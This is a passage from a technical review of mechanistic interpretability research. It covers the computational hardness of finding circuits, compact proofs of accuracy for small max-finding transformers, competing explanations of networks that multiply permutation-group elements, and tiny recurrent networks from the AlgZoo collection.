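Hadad and colleagues show that stricter requirements on a circuit take more computation to meet. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of components, or up to about a million checks for 1,000 components. Each check can also require a lot of computation. They tested image-recognition networks, using software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous range of inputs. Circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs often failed when those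 inputs changed slightly.

### What worst-case results mean for trained networks

The hardness results concern the worst case. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no fast method can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every MLP. A particular trained network may still be easy to analyse. The proofs build networks that encode known hard problems, and training may rarely produce networks like these.

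Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but say the available evidence suggests otherwise, since existing programs often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That evidence is weak, because a poor program can also fail on an easy problem. Programs for NP-complete puzzles often do well on practical cases, although the one Alex used on Jane Street's network did not.

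A working circuit can be easier to find when there are many of them. In the XOR network, about one in 31 sub-networks works, so someone guessing at random would soon find one. Showing that no other circuit works as well would be much harder, and the counting results suggest that there is no general shortcut.

The results also don't apply to every way of understanding a network. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network does modular addition by recognising trigonometry in it, rather than by searching through sub-networks. Complexity theory doesn't limit how often researchers will recognise something in a network, but it also doesn't help them when they can't.

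## Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Researchers who understand the method a network uses should need far less computation to prove that it is accurate than to run it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this as a test of understanding. If researchers can't produce such a proof, their explanation probably has a gap.

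The test is harsher than an ordinary ablation because researchers must assume that the parts they haven't explained take the worst possible values. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

### Length and tightness

A compact proof establishes a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". The first part of the proof is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with a given layout. The second part is that calculation, done with the weights of one particular network. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The tightness of the bound is the proven accuracy divided by the network's true accuracy.

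Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight lower bound on its accuracy, but the proof is very long. A bound of 0% requires no calculation, but it is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. To get something in between, researchers replace part of the network with a simpler description and subtract an allowance for the worst effect the difference could have. Each simplification shortens the proof but lowers the bound by the size of its allowance, which is small when the explanation is good.

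### How the network finds the largest number

The networks in the study receive K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. They are transformers with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 32 activations per position, for a total of 8,320 parameters when K = 4. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible ones. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

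The head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. This increase is almost the same whichever number is last in the list, where the network gives its answer. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 18, 20, 7, 12, about 92% of the attention goes to 20 and 8% to 18. Each number then raises its own logit in proportion to the attention it receives, so 20 gets the highest logit and the network outputs it.

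Lists with close or repeated numbers are harder for the network. In the list 20, 19, 19, 19, the three 19s together draw 47% of the attention. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 contains only such numbers.

Two other influences on the answer are small. The last number affects the logits without passing through the head, and the order of the list slightly affects the attention. Removing the effect of order on the attention scores changed the average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

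Gross and colleagues worked this out on one network, then used summary statistics to confirm that the other 150 behave similarly. Networks trained to match brackets varied much more from seed to seed.

### Three proofs of different lengths

With K = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 141 trillion. A laptop can do this, but each number added to the list multiplies the count of possible lists by 64.

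The next proof avoids checking most of these lists by using the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, which cannot be worse than its worst item. Applying this fact directly gives a bound of 0%, because in the worst case the head puts no attention on the largest number. Gross and colleagues therefore proved a more careful version that accounts for how attention weights depend on each other. To certify the list 18, 20, 7, 12, it is enough to check lists that have 20 as their largest number, end in 12, and fill the other places with only 20s and copies of one other number from the list. Examples are 18, 20, 18, 12 and 7, 20, 7, 12.

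Each remaining case is a combination of the largest number, the last number, a third number, and how often the third number occurs. There are about 180,000 such combinations. The researchers assume the worst order for each one instead of checking every order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly affects these networks. They also calculate the effects of attention, copying and the direct route once, store them in tables, and reuse them for every combination. This is called the cubic proof because its length grows with the cube of the number of possible symbols. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

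An even shorter proof has to avoid checking every value of the third number. To do this, the researchers use how steeply attention falls as numbers get smaller. At full attention, a wrong number can typically raise some wrong logit by about 43, while the right answer usually leads by at least 7. A number one below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's attention, so it could raise a wrong logit by about 13, which is more than that lead. A number three below could raise one by only 1.1, and a number four below by 0.3.

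All numbers far enough below the maximum are therefore harmless, and the proof can treat each as if it were the worst of them. For each combination of largest and last number, the researchers choose a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5, and count every list with another number closer to the largest than that as a mistake. For the network they studied most closely, this rule covers about 6.9% of lists, nearly all of which the network gets right. The resulting subcubic proofs take about 2²¹ operations, or two million.

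Finding the right gaps can take longer than running the network on every input. This search time doesn't count towards the proof's length, because the proof only has to show that the chosen gaps work. The researchers' own time doesn't count either, so a short proof shows that a compact explanation exists, but not how much effort it took to find.

Treating quantities separately also weakens the guarantee. Suppose one contribution to a logit is 10 if the largest number is 30 and −10 if it is 31, while another is −9 and 11 in the same two cases. Their sum is 1 in both cases, but adding the worst value of each gives −10 + (−9) = −19, which can never occur. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting a contribution into its average and a small remainder, adding the average to the other contribution, and only then taking the worst case. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% and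 barely lengthened the proof.

They also tried to avoid calculating the full table of attention scores, which has an entry for each of the 64 × 64 pairs of a last number and an attended number. Any such table is a sum of patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers. In these networks, the main pattern represents the preference for larger numbers and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The researchers can write it down with 128 numbers instead of 4,096, and they treat the rest of the table as an error term.

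| Proof for K = 4 | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic: at most three different numbers per list | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic: small numbers treated alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, main attention patterns plus a careful error bound | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, main attention patterns plus a cheap error bound | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Summarising the attention scores did not shorten the proof overall at this size. The researchers still had to calculate the full table for copying, which was much of the remaining work. They knew that the head copies numbers, but not how it fits 64 of them into 32 activations while keeping them distinct enough to tell apart, and they found no shortcut for checking the copying.

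### What 102 strategies showed

Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 subcubic variants that combine different ways of handling the error terms. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, and some bounds were practically useless. One way of bounding the direct route from the last number to the logits reduced the guarantee to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, presumably lists that repeat a single number four times.

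To measure how much understanding a proof uses, the researchers counted its unexplained dimensions, the values that the calculation has to take from the network without an explanation. The brute-force proof leaves 2³⁰ of them, one for each of 64 logits on each list. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the subcubic ones leave 2¹² to 2¹³. By this measure, the shorter proofs used more understanding. However, the link is partly built into the measure, since a calculation that has to go through more values tends to be longer.

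The evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds comes from comparing networks under the same strategy. Describing the attention by its main pattern alone is more accurate for networks where that pattern is more dominant. In the strategy with the clearest trend, tightness rose by about two percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio between the strongest and second-strongest patterns. The ratio explained 41% of the variation in tightness between networks for K = 4, and 22 to 42% in other settings. This supports the claim, but much of the variation must have other causes.

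Across all the strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. The brute-force proof uses no understanding and is exact. The short proofs depend entirely on the explanation, so every flaw in it loosens their bounds. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when one combines the groups. A loose bound on its own is therefore weak evidence of a bad explanation, and one has to compare proofs of similar length.

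The savings are larger for longer lists. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to 604 more networks, covering K = 5, 10 and 20 and a version with 128 symbols.

| K (64 symbols) | Operations for every input | Accuracy proved by the cubic proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 88.4% |

For K = 20, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof took less than two minutes. The researchers had to estimate the networks' true accuracy, about 99.5%, from a sample.

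Running one of the K = 4 networks on 10,000 random lists would show its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, far closer than any of the short proofs. But such a sample would contain only one or two lists made up entirely of numbers below 7, where the copying is unreliable. The proofs are still useful because they divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately, so they also give guarantees for other mixtures of inputs, including ones chosen to cause mistakes. Strictly, the guarantees apply only to exact arithmetic, because Gross and colleagues did not account for the rounding that computers do.

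Gross and colleagues defend the proofs mainly as a way to measure understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose because they measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, regardless of how researchers found it. The proofs could also help researchers choose between explanations that fit the same network, since one may give a shorter or tighter proof than another. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not give them any new kind of insight into how the networks work.

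### Why small errors lead to useless bounds

The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues report is "compounding structureless errors". After researchers describe the main patterns in a network, what remains often looks like noise. It does little harm in practice, but the researchers may have no short argument for why.

Suppose that 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 to a logit, either up or down, and that the right answer leads by 5. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. If they all point the same way, they add up to 10, which is enough to change the answer. A proof has to rule this out. When the errors follow a pattern, a researcher can use it to show that they cancel. Otherwise the researcher has to add them up for each input, which is the work the proof was supposed to avoid.

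The problem gets worse as the network grows. With 10,000 such parts, random errors typically add up to 10, but the worst case is 1,000. That is a hundred times the typical total, compared with ten times in the smaller example.

Errors grow even faster when parts multiply each other. These networks compute attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remainders could change the difference between two scores. In the units of the table below, increasing a number by one changes the score by about 7.

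| How to bound the leftover effect | Bound | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and look at the result | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then use only the most the product can stretch any input | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most each one can stretch an input, then multiply these four figures | 43 | 6 |
| Find the overall size of the entries in each one, then multiply these four figures | 2,732 | 390 |

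For the network examined most closely, the true value (top row) is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring numbers. The method in the table that takes the least computation gives a bound almost 1,500 times as large. That bound is 390 times the difference between neighbouring numbers, which is too loose to prove even that the head gives more weight to 63 than to 0.

Gross and colleagues found better methods by hand. One multiplies some of the matrices and gives a bound of 5.67, which is less than one step. Another multiplies none of them and gives a bound of 97, or about 14 steps. These methods account for most of the difference between the guarantees of 67.5% and 31.6% in the earlier table.

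The remainders also had some structure. When the researchers replaced their entries with random values of the same size, the largest effect was about 1.31, well below the actual 1.85. They suspect that training allows larger errors for larger numbers, because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the second-largest number in the list. A better explanation might therefore describe part of the remainder. But they also suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up.

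If so, one option is to give up the guarantee and assume that unexplained errors are independent of each other, which gives mechanistic estimates instead of proofs. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) did this for a network of the same design with K = 10. It estimated the average probability the network gave the right answer at 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990.

### Nonlinear and larger networks

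The networks in the original study had no MLP. Yip and colleagues extended the approach to the MLP of a Pizza network. This MLP approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. A standard error bound depends on how steep the curve can get and how wide the rectangles are, so one calculation bounds the error for every input.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the bound on the approximation error was between 48 and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5%. The bound is informative, since it is below 100%, but it is at least ten times too high. This is again because errors partly cancel when the rectangles cover one stretch of the curve too thickly and the next too thinly. They did not know how to account for this without a lot of computation. The bound also covers only one layer's output, so it doesn't by itself guarantee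 the network's accuracy.

Of the 151 trained networks, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every unit. In those 100 networks, the actual error was below 10% for 295 of 358 frequencies, while the median bound on the error was 40%. A cruder bound that ignores the integral gives 85%. Researchers have since used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that multiply group elements.

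For each of these proofs, people had to work out an argument for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how one might automate this for language models. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in all layers of a model as sums of a few recurring patterns, called features. The test model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories, and the crosscoder had 1,536 features.

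The proposed proof goes through the model layer by layer. If ε is the largest possible error in the description of one layer, the error in the next is at most

K · ε + δ

Here K is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference in its input (not the length of a list, as before), and δ is the new error from describing that layer. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01 in every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.31 after five and 10.23 after ten. The true error may stay small, but the proof has to cover the case where every layer magnifies the previous errors as much as it can.

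Much of the new error in each layer comes from features that affect the same unit. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, so one can't work out each feature's effect separately and add up the results. The paper's solution is to keep only the strongest feature at each unit and treat the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total strength of the features at a unit. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in the error in reconstructing the activations, and to 80% with a 20% increase.

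This gave informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous. The method also doesn't fully handle attention or the steps that rescale activations between layers.

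## Rival explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Three teams studied nearly identical networks that multiply elements of a group, and gave three different explanations of how the networks work. These networks have provided the clearest test so far of compact proofs as a way to choose between explanations.

### Rearranging three objects

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into one. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other element unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. Two examples are addition modulo p and the set of all rearrangements of n objects, called Sₙ.

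The six elements of S₃ are the ways to rearrange three objects in places 1, 2 and 3. The element 312 moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2. The product xy means doing y first and then x. For example, if y = 213, which swaps the first two places, and x = 132, which swaps the last two, then the object in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3. The object in place 2 moves to place 1 and stays there, and the one in place 3 ends up in place 2, so xy = 312. Doing x first gives 231, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

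The networks receive x and y as bare symbols and have to output their product. Most of the research uses S₅, which has 120 elements and therefore 14,400 possible inputs. The networks have one hidden layer, typically with 128 ReLU units. Each unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies the ReLU. It then multiplies the result by a number that depends on z and adds this to the logit of each candidate answer z. A unit therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, one each for x, y and z. The three explanations describe different patterns in these lists.

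### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that the product of two elements' matrices is the matrix of their product. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labelled 1, 2 and 3, each rearrangement in S₃ is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. Another representation, called the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

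A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including the sign and a four-dimensional "standard" representation that corresponds to the triangle. For a representation ρ, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each candidate z, multiply ρ(xy) by the inverse of ρ(z) and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, the trace, is the logit of z.

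If z is the right answer, the result is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by a third of a turn. In the example above, 312 scores 2, the three single swaps score 0, and 123 and 231 score −1. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

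Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network trained on S₅. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only this part of the logits reduced the error by 70%. The two representations also accounted for nearly all of the embeddings and 94% of the output weights. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign, and two were never active.

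The researchers could also read the matrix ρ(xy) off the hidden activations almost exactly. Removing the standard representation's ρ(xy) from the activations raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of a network that gives every answer the same probability. Removing ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference.

This is strong evidence that ρ(xy) matters, but it doesn't show how the network computes it. In the 119 standard units, ρ(xy) accounted for only 11% of the variance, compared with 77% for ρ(x) and ρ(y). The researchers worked out the multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition had the same gap.

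### Sorting elements into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that the ReLU's inputs fell into a few tight clusters, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S₃, the elements 123 and 213 form one, because both keep the object in place 3 where it is, and so do their products. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. Multiplying from the left gives cosets that divide the six elements into sets by where they send the object in place 3, and multiplying from the right gives cosets that divide them by which object they bring to place 3.

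On this account, a typical unit tests a single fact about the product, such as whether xy moves the object in place 2 to place 3:

1. The list for y gives a number that depends only on where y sends the object in place 2.
2. The list for x gives a number that depends only on which place x empties into place 3. If this is the place where y left the object, the two numbers cancel.
3. If they don't cancel, xy does not make this move. A positive total then activates the unit, which favours answers that don't make the move either.
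4. The ReLU discards negative totals, so another unit with the signs reversed has to cover those cases.

There are nine such facts for S₃ and 25 for S₅, and together they identify the product. Other units do the same with different subgroups, including the subgroup of even rearrangements.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and compared each unit with all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 of S₆. More than 99% of the units showed some clustering by coset, and most were almost exactly constant on each coset. When the researchers deleted the units without this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

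They also altered the networks to test predictions of their account. If the networks rely on whether the two numbers cancel, reversing the signs of both should do no harm, while reversing only one should destroy accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because a single unit can then detect both positive and negative totals. With this change, the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

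### Evidence that fits more than one account

Stander and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits cosets. For example, a network that counted shared cosets would have the same logits as one that multiplied matrices. In S₃, the trace for a candidate z equals the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1. The product 312 agrees with itself on three objects, with each single swap on one, and with 123 and 231 on none, which gives the scores 2, 0 and −1 again.

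The weights don't show which explanation is right either. A list with one number for each place where y might send an object always consists of a constant plus values from the triangle representation, so units that sort elements into cosets would seem to specialise in that representation. Both explanations also pick out largely the same weights, so removing those weights should harm the network whichever is right. Apart from the sign, Stander and colleagues found no evidence of the matrices or of their multiplication in the networks.

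Their own interventions had the same weakness. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot use cosets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
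|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Taking the absolute value again reduced the error, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Every intervention had the effect the coset account predicts, even though that account must be false for these networks.

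Stander and colleagues had warned that researchers should treat proposed mechanisms as "theories until they have been thoroughly tested", and they became confident in their own theory only after these interventions. The results could have refuted the theory, but they did little to rule out alternatives, because nobody had checked how a network with a different mechanism would respond to the same interventions.

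### Rho-sets

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that combines parts of both earlier ones. It uses rho-sets, which are sets of points that the matrices of a representation ρ rearrange among themselves. The corners of the triangle are a rho-set for S₃, since every rotation or reflection takes corners to corners. The rho-set can be the corners of a tetrahedron for the standard representation of S₄, and five evenly spaced points in four dimensions for that of S₅.

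The network has at least one unit for each ordered pair of points b and b′, and all these units share a direction a. Up to scaling, the logit of z is

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs. For the triangle, this formula reduces to comparing places. Choose a direction along which corners 1, 2 and 3 lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 (only the differences matter). Each of the nine units handles one possible move, from place j to place i:

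1. Find the place where y sends the object in place j.
2. Find the place from which x brings an object to place i.
3. Subtract the first number from the second and apply the ReLU.
4. Lower the score of every candidate that makes this move by the result.

When x = 132 and y = 213, three units are active. They subtract one point for moving the object in place 1 to place 2, two points for leaving the object in place 2 where it is, and one point for moving the object in place 2 to place 3.

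| Candidate | Penalised moves | Rho-set score | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 (right) | none | 0 | 2 |
| 213 | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 132 | 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 321 | 2 stays | −2 | 0 |
| 123 | 2 stays | −2 | −1 |
| 231 | 1 to 2, 2 to 3 | −2 | −1 |

The right answer never loses points, because the two places are the same for each of its moves. A wrong answer always loses points, because the differences for its three moves add up to zero, and unless they are all zero, at least one must be positive.

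No unit in this circuit multiplies matrices, but the traces still explain 80% of the variance in its scores, close to the 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues found in their network. The circuit also explains the effect of the absolute value. Replacing ReLU(t) with |t| doubles every score, because ReLU(t) = ½(t + |t|) and the t terms cancel in the sum over all units.

Each list in a rho-set unit is constant on cosets and comes from a single representation, as the earlier teams had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that any list with both properties must have the rho-set form. Their account therefore adds nothing about a single list beyond the two earlier observations, but it does explain how the units work together. The coset account doesn't specify which numbers a unit assigns to the different places, and with a bad choice the total could be close to zero even when the product doesn't make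 the move. It also gives little information about the output weights.

The new account also helps explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks on S₅ and found that they learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest rho-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest rho-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. But Chughtai and colleagues describe three of the frequencies as approximately equal, so part of that order may be chance.

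### Comparing the accounts by proof

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs for 100 networks trained on S₅. The proof based on rho-sets works as follows:

1. Label each unit with its representation and points, and build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Run the idealised network on one pair of inputs to see how far the right answer is ahead. Its scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the lead is the same for every pair. In the S₃ example, it is always one point.
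3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is greater than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

For the coset account, they averaged each unit's values over its cosets and assumed the worst about everything the account leaves open.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
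|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Rho-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Rho-sets, only the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not reported separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful guarantee from the matrix account, which treats the ReLU step as a black box.

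Wu and colleagues examined the networks with no guarantee and found two common departures from the rho-set account. In some networks, the direction a varied from unit to unit. These networks had larger weights and a higher error, so training may have left them with a worse solution. In others, some pairs of points had no unit. They suspect these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the Pizza networks approximate an integral. At least one of the two problems affected 45% of the networks trained on S₅, 48% of those trained on S₄, and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of even rearrangements of five objects.

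All the examined networks showed both patterns the earlier teams had reported. Someone who checked only for those patterns would have concluded that every network was explained. The failed proofs showed that about half were not, even though these networks also solve the task.

The guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. The idealised coset networks gave the right answer the highest logit, but its lead was smaller than the limit on how far the real networks' logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also proved that a network working by cosets would be perfectly accurate if its weights met some extra conditions, but the trained networks did not closely meet them. Their rho-set proofs gave no meaningful guarantee about the networks' error, which depends on how confident the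 answers are as well as whether they are right.

### Later work on the same task

The rho-set account may explain a negative result in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for signs that networks treat the identity as a special element, since multiplying by it is trivial for a person, but accuracy on questions involving the identity followed overall accuracy. In an ideal rho-set circuit, the right answer leads the others by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the identity has no special role. The researchers could, however, train simple probes to detect whether both inputs belonged to certain subgroups.

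Theoretical work supports part of the account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU and that train on every pair of elements. They proved that, under an approximation that holds early in training, each unit almost always settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that differs). The unit's weights within this representation also reduce to a column of numbers times a row of numbers, as Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks. Their proof that the units together give the right answers covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For other groups, He and colleagues rely on experiments.

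*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes this column-and-row form as essentially equivalent to rho-sets. But Wu and colleagues also require that each point of the set stay in place under some group element other than the identity, which the form alone does not guarantee.

It remains unclear which representations a network will learn. He and colleagues found that on S₄, more units learned the higher-dimensional representations, which tend to have a larger share of the random starting weights. Marchetti and colleagues proved that networks starting with weights close to zero learn representations one at a time and tend to learn low-dimensional ones first. This tendency is slight for products of two elements and stronger for longer products. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how many units use a representation and the other concerns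 when the network learns it. But neither lets researchers predict the result of a particular training run, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations as an open problem.

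## Networks that find the second-largest number

A network that multiplies elements of S₅ has about 46,000 parameters, and the best explanation of such networks fits only about half of the networks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has studied much smaller networks to find the size at which a complete explanation becomes possible. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The largest one that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also worked hard on one with 432 parameters but did not fully explain it.

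They have spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 9, 5, the right answer is the third position. The hidden state h is a list of d activations, and each new number x changes it as follows:

h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ)

logits = V hₙ

u holds one weight per unit for the incoming number, W holds a weight from every unit to every unit, and V holds a weight from every unit to each of the n possible answers. The network has no biases, so with d units it has d + d² + nd parameters.

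| Hidden units (d) | Length of sequence (n) | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

These accuracies are for numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Two tests of an explanation

The Alignment Research Center treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does its task. The estimate must be deduced from the weights rather than measured by running the network on sample inputs, but unlike a compact proof, it comes with no guarantee.

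Mechanistic estimates can be very inaccurate. For example, someone who knew only that a network chooses among ten positions might estimate its accuracy at 10%, but the largest network in the table achieves 95.3%. The researchers therefore use two tests to judge an estimate.

One test compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks because running them takes so little computation. The 432-parameter network needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications per sequence, so three million are enough to test it on 1,000 random sequences, which typically gives its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as close with the same number of multiplications. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so the researchers add enough noise to the weights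 to change the accuracy noticeably and average the squared error over many noisy copies.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence is left over. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ counts as k bits of surprise, so ten coin flips all landing heads count as ten bits. The researchers first count the surprise in the explanation, which comes from every check of the weights that could have turned out otherwise. They then add whatever is still surprising about the network's actual accuracy, given the estimate.

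They compare this total with the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network, roughly a measure of how unlikely random weights are to do as well. If the total is no larger, they consider the network fully understood. An explanation that consists of a huge list of separate checks fails this test, because it accounts for the surprising accuracy with a list that is itself surprising.

The researchers generally consider full understanding harder to achieve than matching sampling, and they now concentrate on matching sampling.

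### Ten parameters

The smallest network in the table reads two numbers, a and then b, and has to give the position of the smaller one. Call its hidden units P and Q. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number changes none of the answers. The researchers used this to rescale the units so that their weights for the incoming number are 1 and −1. After the first number, P is therefore ReLU(a) and Q is ReLU(−a). After the second number, their new values are

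P′ = ReLU(b − αP + βQ)

Q′ = ReLU(−b + γP − δQ)

In the trained network, α and δ are positive and at most 1, while β and γ are at least 1. P′ favours the first position and Q′ favours the second.

The researchers also built a version by hand in which α, β, γ and δ are all exactly 1 and the two logits are P′ − Q′ and Q′ − P′.

| Input (a, b) | P, Q after the first number | P′, Q′ after the second number | Logits | Answer |
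|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Second position |
| 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | First position |

Since P − Q always equals a, the units compute ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b), the same two terms that the midpoint network used to find the larger of two numbers. The hand-built version is therefore correct for every pair of different numbers.

The trained network is slightly messier. As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network without biases computes a weighted sum of its inputs. On a plot with a and b as the axes, each region where the same units stay active is a wedge with its tip at the origin. If a is positive, only P is active after the first number, and there are three wedges. The last column shows the second position's logit minus the first position's.

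| Value of b | Active units at the end | Difference between the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Below αa | Q | Proportional to γa − b |
| Between αa and γa | P and Q | k₁a − k₂b |
| Above γa | P | Proportional to αa − b |

The difference should be positive if b is smaller than a, and negative if b is larger. When b is below αa, it is also below a and γa, so the difference is correctly positive. When b is above γa, it is also above a and αa, so the difference is correctly negative. There are three more wedges like these for negative a.

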